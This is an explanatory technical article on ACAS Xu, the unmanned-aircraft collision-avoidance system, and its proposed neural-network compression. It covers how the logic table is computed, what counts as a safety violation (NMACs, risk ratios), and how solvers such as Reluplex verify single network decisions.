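# Testing neural-network aircraft collision avoidance controllers such as ACAS Xu for safety violations

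## What is ACAS Xu, and why was a neural network proposed for it?

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, with "u" for unmanned) is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and issues an instruction to turn when a collision threatens. Its decision logic is a very large table of numbers that engineers compute in advance. Because the table is so large, a group of American researchers proposed replacing it with a neural network, which is a function with adjustable parameters, trained to reproduce the table's entries from far less stored data. Their early prototype, made of 45 small networks, has become a standard test case for checking whether neural controllers are safe.

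Onboard collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists airspace design and flight planning as the first layer (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound ones at even altitudes) and air traffic control as the second. In less structured airspace, pilots also watch for other aircraft themselves. An onboard system acts when those layers have failed, mostly in the final minute before impact. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder, and the system's output is an advisory. Jet transports now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, so even a new controller that rarely fails could increase the collision rate.

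Large aircraft carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which came into broad use in the mid-1990s and runs on hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and advises the pilot to climb or descend if they will pass too close. In earlier modelling cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews complied. But TCAS produces many nuisance alerts in dense traffic, and changing any one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. At the start of the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration began to support a successor, ACAS X, in which an optimisation procedure replaces the hand-written rules. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, gives vertical advisories as TCAS does. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, has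 weaker climbs and descents to choose from, so it also gives horizontal advisories. The 45 neural networks cover only this horizontal logic, so they command turns but not climbs or descents.

### How engineers compute the table

The design starts with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward or penalty at each step. For the horizontal logic, a state has seven variables: the distance ρ to the intruder, its bearing θ, its heading ψ relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The actions are the five advisories, which are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per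 second. Turns don't affect altitude, so τ alone can represent the vertical situation, which keeps the state small.

The transition probabilities account for uncertainties such as how the intruder will manoeuvre and how long a pilot will take to respond. Collision states carry a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The table therefore balances safety against nuisance, and so would a perfect copy of it.

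Dynamic programming then computes a value Q(s, a) for every state s and advisory a: the total reward to expect from giving that advisory now and the best ones afterwards. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of arriving in state s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. In practice the calculation starts at the moment of collision and works backwards one second at a time. At each state, it takes each of the five advisories in turn and averages the values of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It stores the five averages and uses the best one as the value of that state.

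Some of the resulting advisories look odd. In a vertical example that Katz and colleagues plot, the best action in one region just before impact is to give no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would still help. When the intruder is further away and at nearly the same altitude, it is better to wait until it is clear whether the intruder will end up above or below. Giving no advisory close to an intruder is therefore not necessarily a fault, which makes it harder to specify what a correct network must do.

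In flight, the exact state is never known, so the tracker supplies a set of possible states with weights. For each advisory, the logic takes the weighted average of the stored values over that set, then issues the advisory with the best average.

### Too large for certified avionics

The horizontal table covers 120 million states with five values each, for a total of 600 million numbers, or more than 2 GB. This table has already been reduced. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the raw output of dynamic programming was hundreds of gigabytes, which the designers cut by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the values change smoothly.

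Any laptop could hold a 2 GB table, but the designers wanted logic that would run on computers already installed in aircraft, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Aircraft computers have improved since then, but not enough to hold the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, while the table would need 4 GB or more.

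The first neural-network proposal came in 2016, when Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two compression methods in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. One, called origami, folded the table along its symmetries and removed the redundant parts. The other trained a single deep network with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters, which cut storage by a factor of 1,000. The researchers acknowledged that a network raised significant certification concerns. Origami could not shrink the table far enough without hurting performance. Decision trees did no better. At sizes up to 100 MB, they gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, while the 2.4 MB network did so in about 2%.

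### From one network to 45

In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly the same value, so a tiny numerical error in the network's output can change which one ranks first. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized underrating the best advisory or overrating any other more heavily than errors in the harmless direction, which raised agreement on turns to 90–94%. Training the network to name only the best advisory would have been easier, but the system needs the values to average over uncertain states and to weigh several intruders against each other.

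The single large network was also too slow, taking 50 times as long as a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders nearby, the system may need hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories, on an old processor. The remedy was to split the table by previous advisory (five possibilities) and by τ (nine values) and train a small network on each of the 45 pieces. Since those two variables now select the network, each network has only five inputs, and only one of the 45 runs for any given state. This cut the run time to 97% of the original table's.

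Each network in the version that researchers test has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one score per advisory. (The 2018 article describes layers of 45 neurons.) The neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and the whole set has just under 600,000, about as many as the single large network had. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 2.4 MB, close to the roughly 3 MB that most descriptions give.

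### One decision, from sensor values to a turn

The networks have a fixed operating range, which Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, take from the original training ranges:

| Variable | Meaning | Range | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | network input |
| θ | bearing of the intruder from the ownship's heading | −π to π rad | network input |
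| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π rad | network input |
| v_own | ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | network input |
| v_int | intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | network input |
| τ | time to loss of vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s | selects the network |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five advisories | selects the network |

Beyond 60,760 ft, which is ten nautical miles, the output is always clear of conflict.

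*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses an example in which the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, both at the same altitude, and the ownship's sensors first detect the intruder from 8,000 ft away. If the two are also head-on, so that θ is 0 and ψ is π, the gap closes at 1,300 ft/s, which leaves about six seconds before they collide.

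The aircraft are level with each other, so τ is 0, and no alert is active, so the previous advisory is clear of conflict. These two values determine which of the 45 networks the controller uses. The controller then rescales the five remaining numbers, because the networks were trained on inputs with a mean of zero and a range of one. The relative heading of π, for instance, becomes 0.5. The network returns five scores. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 0.9 for clear of conflict, 0.5 for weak left, 0.4 for weak right, 0.2 for strong left and 0.1 for strong right. Lower scores are better in these networks, so the advisory is strong right.

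One second later the ownship has turned 3 degrees to the right. The intruder is about 6,700 ft away and a little over 3 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose. The previous advisory is now strong right, so a different network determines the next advisory, which may or may not continue the turn.

An open-loop test checks a single advisory without simulating the flight that follows. A typical open-loop property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A closed-loop test tracks the aircraft from second to second to see whether they end in a near mid-air collision, which means within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Bak and Tran point out that most work on these networks has been open-loop, although good single decisions do not guarantee separation because a later advisory can undo an earlier one. Their own closed-loop analysis is also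 simplified, since it assumes perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They reason that a safe system should at least be safe under those conditions.

Papers differ on whether the lowest or the highest score marks the best advisory. The 2018 article uses the highest, as do several later systems. Katz and colleagues use both conventions in one article, lowest cost in one passage and highest value in another. The two are equivalent apart from the sign, but a test script with the wrong convention would select the worst of the five advisories in every state.

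### Open-source substitutes and the published standards

Parts of ACAS X were still under development and not public in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified open-source systems, which they call notional examples inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. Both were built as described above, from decision process to table to networks, and both choose the advisory with the highest score.

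HorizontalCAS gives the same five turning advisories as ACAS Xu. It fixes the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, which leaves three inputs, and it uses 40 networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each. The networks match the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. Christensen and colleagues, who call the system HCAS, give 200 ft/s for both aircraft, so results from different papers may concern slightly different problems. VerticalCAS issues nine advisories about climbing and descending. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with the same hidden layers as those in HorizontalCAS. They match its table 94.9% of the time.

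These systems are convenient because anyone can regenerate the table and compare a network with it. But according to Christensen and colleagues, the state spaces in the full ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu specifications are up to four orders of magnitude larger.

The published ACAS X standards use numeric tables. In 2025, Katz and colleagues, some of them from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described the ACAS X logic as a lookup table of costs and mentioned neural compression only as recent research. That still appears to hold in 2026, as Christensen and colleagues work on proof-of-concept systems and treat certifying a neural version as a future task. The storage problem therefore did not prevent a table-based standard for ACAS Xu, and a collision in a test of the 45 networks is evidence about a research prototype, not about equipment in service.

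## What counts as a safety violation?

Researchers who test these networks report four kinds of findings as safety violations, and a network can pass the test for one kind but fail the test for another. The network may break an open-loop property by giving a forbidden advisory for some input. It may disagree with the table that engineers trained it to copy. It may fail to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in a simulated encounter, a scenario in which two aircraft come close. Over a large population of encounters, it may leave too much of the collision risk in place, as measured by the risk ratio.

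### One encounter, different verdicts

In the head-on example from the previous section, two aircraft at the same altitude are 8,000 ft apart and closing at 1,300 ft/s. If the ownship turns exactly as advised and the intruder flies straight, the distance at which they pass follows from simple geometry. If the ownship starts a strong turn at once and holds it, they pass about 690 ft apart. With a weak turn, they pass only about 350 ft apart, well inside the 500 ft limit for an NMAC. But the open-loop property for an intruder straight ahead requires only a turn of some kind, so a network that advises a weak turn satisfies the property even though following its advice leads to an NMAC.

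A network can also violate the property without causing a collision. Suppose the intruder first appears 20,000 ft away, and the network outputs "clear of conflict" for one second before switching to a strong turn advisory. The first output violates the property, but the aircraft still pass about 3,700 ft apart.

Disagreement with the table is an equally weak indicator of harm. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could steer the ownship towards the intruder and cause an NMAC. In the 8,000 ft example, a network that advises a weak turn where the table advises a strong one makes this kind of mistake. But a disagreement can also help. The single large network that Julian and colleagues trained differed from the table in 2.02% of states, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters its probability of an NMAC was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. The table has values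 only at grid points and uses the nearest point for states in between, while the network varies smoothly. In one encounter that they plot, a network alerted seven seconds before the table did and so avoided an NMAC. The 2.02% figure also weights all grid points equally, including any that real traffic never comes near.

The advisory a network should match also depends on "online costs", which the system uses to adjust the stored values during operation. For example, after a strong turn, it lowers the scores of clear of conflict and weak turns so that strong alerts do not end too early. Julian and colleagues found that some networks matched the stored table well but reversed their turns more often than expected in simulation, because the adjustments changed the networks' advisories less than the table's. Comparing the networks with the stored table alone would not have revealed this.

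### The near mid-air collision

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs only when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. According to Katz and colleagues, one practical reason to count NMACs instead of collisions is that a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point without modeling its shape. NMACs are also more frequent than collisions, so the same number of simulated encounters gives a steadier estimate. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is a collision, so the large network's NMAC rate of 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to fewer than 1.3 collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters.

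The dimensions are a convention, whose history Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) trace in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A study group set up by the US aviation authority in 1968 used a separation of less than 500 ft in any direction. The cylinder with separate horizontal and vertical limits came from a 1983 safety study of TCAS. People who worked on early TCAS development told Weinert and colleagues that the main consideration was the size of the aircraft that would carry it, and a minor one was the rounding of altitude readings. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification for making the horizontal limit five times the vertical one. *On-Board equipment dependent Near Midair Collision volume definition for cooperative UAVs* (2022) traces the dimensions to 4,500 near misses from 1968 in which pilots had estimated the distances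 themselves, and calls data of that quality unacceptable today.

According to the same article, the standard NMAC volume is far too large for two drones with wingspans of a metre or less, and using it makes estimates of how many drones an airspace can hold too pessimistic. Weinert and colleagues propose a smaller volume, the sNMAC, for encounters between drones with wingspans of up to 25 ft, which covers 1,725 of the 2,438 active models in an industry database. They look for the smallest cylinder in which at most about one sNMAC in ten would be a collision, so that an sNMAC would mean roughly the same for small drones as an NMAC does for crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu, which covers larger unmanned aircraft, keeps the standard definition.

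Formal studies, which try to prove that no NMAC can happen, often change the vertical condition. The horizontal networks receive τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, but not altitude. Bak and Tran therefore call a state unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and τ is zero. They consider flights in which τ stays at zero throughout and flights in which it falls by one every second, reaching zero at the moment of the NMAC. Neither case covers an encounter in which the aircraft lose vertical separation first and come within 500 ft horizontally a few seconds later.

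Bak and Tran also check positions only once a second, although they note that their method could be extended to continuous time. At a closing speed of 1,300 ft/s, an aircraft crosses the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC cylinder in less than 0.8 seconds, so an NMAC could begin and end between two checks. Because checking once a second can miss an NMAC but cannot report one that didn't happen, it weakens a claim of safety more than a report of failure.

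### The risk ratio

For Clavière and colleagues, a safe controller prevents NMACs whatever the initial state of the two aircraft, so a single NMAC is enough to refute the claim. Aviation authorities have used a more tolerant standard. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, a review written for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, explains that safety studies of collision avoidance systems have always set out to estimate the risk ratio. In principle it compares collisions, but in practice analysts count NMACs:

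$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

A risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. A ratio below 1 means that the system prevents more NMACs than it causes. The NMAC probabilities that Julian and colleagues report are not risk ratios, because they compare the network with the lookup table rather than with an aircraft that has no system.

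To see what lies behind a ratio, an analyst can simulate each encounter twice, once with the system switched off and once with it on. An NMAC that happens both times is unresolved. One that happens only with the system on is induced. The ratio is then the sum of two parts:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{unresolved}}}{N_{\text{without}}} + \frac{N_{\text{induced}}}{N_{\text{without}}}$$

where N_without is the number of NMACs with the system off. Here is an invented test of 10,000 equally weighted encounters:

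| | NMAC with system | No NMAC with system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC without system | 20 (unresolved) | 180 (resolved) | 200 |
| No NMAC without system | 10 (induced) | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

The risk ratio is 30/200, or 0.15 (0.10 unresolved plus 0.05 induced), so the system has reduced the number of NMACs by 85%. In 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agreed that collision avoidance logic must achieve a ratio below 0.18 when the intruder has no such system, under a prescribed set of assumptions. By comparison, 0.15 looks good, but the system caused a third of the remaining NMACs, in encounters that would have ended harmlessly without it. A controller with 30 unresolved NMACs and no induced ones would have the same ratio.

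The ratio also depends on the traffic. If the test had included twice as many harmless encounters of the same kind, the system would have induced 20 NMACs instead of 10, and the ratio would have risen to 40/200, or 0.20, with no change to the controller. Carpenter reports the same effect in real models, where the induced part of the ratio goes up when analysts lower the assumed rate of collisions without the system. He adds that the ratio gets worse as the NMAC volume gets larger, so a ratio for small drones based on sNMACs would not be comparable with one based on standard NMACs.

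Aviation authorities have approved systems that are known to induce some risk. In 1993 an ICAO panel estimated that out of 100 critical near misses, an earlier version of TCAS would resolve 93, leave 7 and add 4 new ones. A later European study, summarised by Carpenter, was less favourable. It found a risk ratio of 0.229 against intruders without a system, of which 0.137 was induced, so the system caused most of the remaining risk. Carpenter argues that the system still reduces the total. If it cut the collisions in an airspace from ten a year to one, there would be nine fewer, even if the system had caused the remaining one.

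Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. They found one such collision in the 45 networks, in a tail chase where the ownship was already moving clear. The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. A regulator deciding whether to require a system has reason to care most about the net effect. An engineer looking for faults needs to find the induced collisions, because in each one doing nothing would have been better, and a single combined ratio does not identify them.

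A low ratio also does not establish that flying is safe, because it does not measure how often dangerous encounters occur. A NASA appendix, *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, describes how to calculate the ratio a system must achieve to make the airspace safe enough. Analysts estimate how often encounters happen and how risky they are without the system, then choose a target level of safety for the airspace. If traffic without the system would produce 50 NMACs per million flight hours and the target were 5, the required ratio would be 5/50, or 0.1.

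### Hard cases

From some positions, no sequence of the five advisories can prevent an NMAC. The 8,000 ft example reaches such a position if the network waits one second, because the gap shrinks to 6,700 ft and even an immediate strong turn then gives a miss distance of only about 485 ft. The network is at fault if it had the chance to turn at 8,000 ft, but if the sensors first detected the intruder at 6,700 ft, any network would have failed and the cause is the sensor range. Both cases count as unresolved NMACs in the risk ratio, so a tester who wants to assign blame has to check whether an earlier advisory would have worked. A claim that a controller is safe also needs some limit on what the intruder may do because, as Bak and Tran point out, an intruder that is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres against it can always defeat the system.

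An encounter that seems hopeless may still be avoidable, though. In another of Bak and Tran's counterexamples (cases that violate the stated property), the network issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, ten nautical miles away, and the slow ownship still ends up in an NMAC. But an intruder at 1,000 ft/s takes about a minute to cover that distance, during which even an ownship at 100 ft/s travels 6,000 ft. A better sequence of turns would probably have avoided the NMAC. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since clear of conflict leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre into danger. Either change would alter the system's design, not just the accuracy of the neural-network copy.

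Border cases, by contrast, are violations that may not matter, because at the boundary between two advisories the second-best is almost as good as the best. Domain experts have dismissed some counterexamples for this reason, as the next section describes. When the table is available, a tester can separate near-ties from serious errors by looking up how much worse the network's choice scores than the table's. Even in a true tie, either choice is acceptable only for a single decision, not necessarily for a series of them. In an exactly head-on encounter, turning left and turning right are equally good, but a network that alternated between them every second would steer the aircraft almost straight into the intruder.

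Needless alerts are not safety violations in any of the four senses, unless someone writes an open-loop property that forbids them. Testers measure them anyway, because a controller that ordered turns all the time could satisfy many safety properties and be useless. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) counts every advisory except clear of conflict as an alert. Julian and colleagues report three rates, each a probability per encounter:

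- P(Alert): the system gives an alert.
- P(Reversal): the system reverses the direction of its advisory.
- P(Split): the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict and then has to alert again.

These measures need to be read together with the NMAC rate. The first set of 45 small networks alerted in 57% of encounters, compared with 67% for the table, but reversed more often (4.8% against 2.7%) and had about 25% more NMACs. P(Alert) also counts both necessary and unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues consider the frequency of alerts in non-dangerous encounters the main operational measure, since too many of them tire pilots and erode their trust. Lost trust can become a safety problem if pilots start ignoring advisories. ICAO's limit for the risk ratio is 0.04 when the intruder also carries a system and its pilot follows the advisories, but 0.32 when that pilot ignores them.

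Finally, the table itself may be wrong. Julian and colleagues found that theirs produced too many split advisories and corrected it before training the 45 small networks. A network that copied the earlier table perfectly would have reproduced the fault while showing no disagreement with the table. That fault affected the quality of alerts, but the table also produces NMACs in simulation, and a perfect copy would produce the same ones. Closed-loop simulation can expose such errors, provided the simulated intruders do not simply behave as the designers assumed when they computed the table.

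## How is a single decision of the network checked?

A tester checks a single decision against an open-loop property, which specifies a range for each of the network's five inputs and a rule that the five scores must obey everywhere in those ranges. Sampling can disprove the property but cannot prove it, because the inputs are continuous and an input that breaks the rule may lie between any two samples. A solver can either find an input that breaks the rule or prove that none exists.

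The standard rules are ten properties that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper named after the solver it introduces. Here are three of them, where "any" means anywhere in the operating range:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (distance) | at least 55,947.691 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | any |
| θ (bearing) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | any |
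| ψ (relative heading) | any | at least 3.10 rad | any |
| v_own | at least 1,145 ft/s | at least 980 ft/s | any |
| v_int | at most 60 ft/s | at least 960 ft/s | any |
| Rule | the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | neither strong turn has the lowest score |
| Networks | all 45 | 42 | 1, for a large vertical separation |

The advisory with the lowest score is the best. When a slow intruder is far away, Property 1 requires only that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a limit, so the network can satisfy the property and still choose a different advisory.

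Property 3 describes a fast, nearly head-on approach. A proof of it shows that the network's output is sensible in an obvious emergency, but not that it prevents NMACs, because the advisory makes almost no difference by then. The aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at more than 1,900 ft/s, so they meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC is already unavoidable. If they are several seconds from losing vertical separation, they will pass each other before they lose it.

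### From a property to a search

The solver searches for a violation, so it starts from the negation of the property. For property 3, a violation is a set of five input values within the stated ranges for which the clear-of-conflict advisory scores no higher than any of the other four. The ranges and score comparisons are linear inequalities, and the weighted sums inside the network are also linear. If these were the only constraints, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, would quickly determine whether a violation exists.

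The ReLUs make the problem hard because each one may be active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is linear and simplex can check it, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Probably no method is fast in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by building small ReLU networks that evaluate logical formulas, so a method that was always fast would also quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

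### An example by hand

The running example in *Reluplex* has one input x, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b$$

(The paper describes the output as always identical to the input. With these weights that is true only when x is not negative. In general, y is the absolute value of x.)

Suppose the property is that y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. The naive method looks for a violation, y ≥ 0.5, in each of the four combinations of states:

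| a | b | Consequence | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | y = x | yes, for x from 0.5 to 1 |
| active | active | x = 0, so y = 0 | no |
| inactive | active | x = 0, so y = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, so y = 0 | no |

Reluplex finds the violation without going through the cases. It treats the input and the output of each neuron as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while:

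1. Every variable starts at 0. A violation needs y to be at least 0.5, so the solver sets y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b, so the solver raises the output of a to 0.5.
3. The input of a is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The solver raises that input to 0.5 as well.
4. The input of a must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The input of b becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

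All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

A proof takes more work. Suppose x can be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the property is that y stays below 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the property. The solver therefore splits on whether a is active, which also determines the state of b. If a is active, x is at least 0, b outputs zero, and y = x, which is at most 1. If a is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Since y stays below 1.5 in both cases, the property holds.

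Reluplex can handle the full networks because splitting on some neurons settles others. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the rest. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. After each round of changes, it recalculates the lowest and highest value each variable can take and removes from the problem any neuron whose input can no longer change sign. If it traces a contradiction to an early split, it can undo several splits at once.

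General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple queries about two of the networks. All eight queries had solutions, and Reluplex found them all, taking at most 93 seconds per query. The linear programming solver Gurobi found three when given four hours per query. Among four solvers for logical and arithmetic constraints, two found two solutions each and the other two found none.

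### Results for the ten properties

The times in the table are totals over all the networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested for each property.

| Property | Situation and rule | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 h |
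| 3 | intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 8 h |
| 4 | intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 3 h |
| 5 | near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | holds on 1 | 5 h |
| 6 | distant intruder: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 50 h |
| 7 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout on 1 | – |
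| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | fails on 1 | 11 h |
| 9 | near intruder, previous advisory weak right: strong left | holds on 1 | 28 h |
| 10 | distant intruder: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 6 h |

Each check tested one property on one network. Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. Property 7 timed out because its input region is the entire operating range.

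Almost all the counterexamples concern property 2, and the researchers later judged them acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. In those 35 cases the property was at fault, not the networks. Testing property 8 revealed a real fault in a network, which disagreed with the lookup table on one input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

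Katz, Barrett and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. They chose five input points arbitrarily. Around three of them the advisory never changed for δ up to 0.1, while around the other two it was stable at 0.025 but not at 0.05. If δ refers to the rescaled inputs that the network receives, 0.025 is roughly 1,500 ft of distance and 9 degrees of bearing, so these changes are not tiny. But testing five points reveals little about a whole network, and a point next to a legitimate boundary between two advisories will always fail the test.

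### Starting from labelled inputs

A tester can choose regions more systematically by starting from a large set of inputs with known correct advisories. The tester groups neighbouring inputs that share an advisory, then tries to prove that the network gives that advisory throughout the space between them. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for one of the 45 networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs.

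In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) report that domain experts listed important values for each of the five inputs, and the team formed every combination. The number of combinations multiplied by the 45 networks is 119.8 million, which matches the 120 million states of the lookup table. The inputs are therefore almost certainly the table's grid points for that network. The labels may be less independent of the network than they sound, because the team ran the network on every point and then verified its advisories, and the paper doesn't state what standard they used to verify them. *DeepSafe* warns that if the labels contain the same mistake as the network, the method will certify the mistake as safe.

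Gopinath and colleagues grouped the inputs with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres. They began with one cluster per advisory and kept dividing any cluster that contained more than one advisory. This produced 7,100 clusters of two or more inputs and 146 single points. Since the edge of a cluster may lie near a legitimate boundary between advisories, they shrank each cluster's radius to the average distance of its points from the centre. They then ran the solver Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each. For each of the four other advisories, Reluplex searched the region for an input where that advisory would score better than the expected one.

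The regions in the proofs are smaller than the clusters. The clustering used ordinary straight-line distance, which is not linear, so Reluplex can't express it. The proofs used Manhattan distance instead, which is the sum of the absolute differences in the five inputs. The region within a given Manhattan distance of the centre lies inside the sphere of the same radius, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the sphere's volume.

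Reluplex proved 18 of the 40 regions uniform. In another 9 it ruled out some of the wrong advisories and timed out on the rest, in 3 it timed out on all of them, and in 6 it found counterexamples. These total 36, and *DeepSafe* does not account for the other four. In their later account, Păsăreanu and colleagues report 177 safe regions, of which 125 are safe against every wrong advisory and 52 only against particular ones. In one of the 125, the network is proved to advise clear of conflict within a Manhattan distance of 0.28 from the centre. If the other four inputs stay fixed, that is about 17,000 ft of distance to the intruder, so one proof can cover a wide range of distances. If the clustering did not change between the two accounts, the 177 regions would be only 2.5% of the clusters.

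The developers of the networks said that a counterexample was likely to be valid only if its relative heading and the two speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search in the six regions that had counterexamples, fixing those three values first at the cluster's centre and then at the combination that occurred most often in the cluster. They found no counterexamples in two of the regions. The experts confirmed that the counterexamples in the other four were valid, but they called the system fairly robust and considered these to be small-range or border cases that were not interesting or crucial enough to matter.

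That judgement is plausible for near-ties. But in some of the cases *DeepSafe* plots, the network advises a strong left turn instead of a strong right. *DeepSafe* doesn't report how much worse the wrong turn's score is in the table, or what the network advises a second later. The experts' opinion is a reason not to treat these cases as failures of the whole system, but it doesn't replace a closed-loop test.

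### Rules from inside the network

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) groups inputs by which neurons they activate, whereas clustering groups inputs that lie close together. The tool runs a set of inputs (288,165 for ACAS Xu) through the network and records which neurons in a chosen layer are active. It then trains a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, to predict the output from that pattern. Each path through the tree that leads to a single output becomes a candidate rule, such as "if neurons 3 and 7 are active and neuron 12 is not, the advisory is strong left" (an invented example).

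Such a rule is only a conjecture, even if it fits every input that produced it. In an example with handwritten digits, three rules that were right on all their training images were right on 95%, 100% and 80% of new ones. The tool therefore uses Marabou, another solver for neural networks, to search for exceptions to its best-supported rule. The tool first tries to prove the rule on a box around all the inputs that support it. If that fails, it tries smaller boxes, and the last contains only a single input, where the proof is certain to succeed. A report that the tool proved a rule therefore means little unless it gives the size of the box.

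For ACAS Xu, testers mainly use the rules to break a long proof into two short ones. To show that inputs in region A always lead to output B, the tester finds a rule under which a pattern in a middle layer guarantees B, then shows that every input in A produces that pattern. The second proof needs only the first half of the network, and the tester can reuse the pattern for other properties with the same output. The gain depends on finding one pattern that covers all of A; otherwise, the tester has to divide A further.

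### Where the tools stand now

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The latest round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), had eleven teams entered by mid-July 2026. The previous round had eight, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

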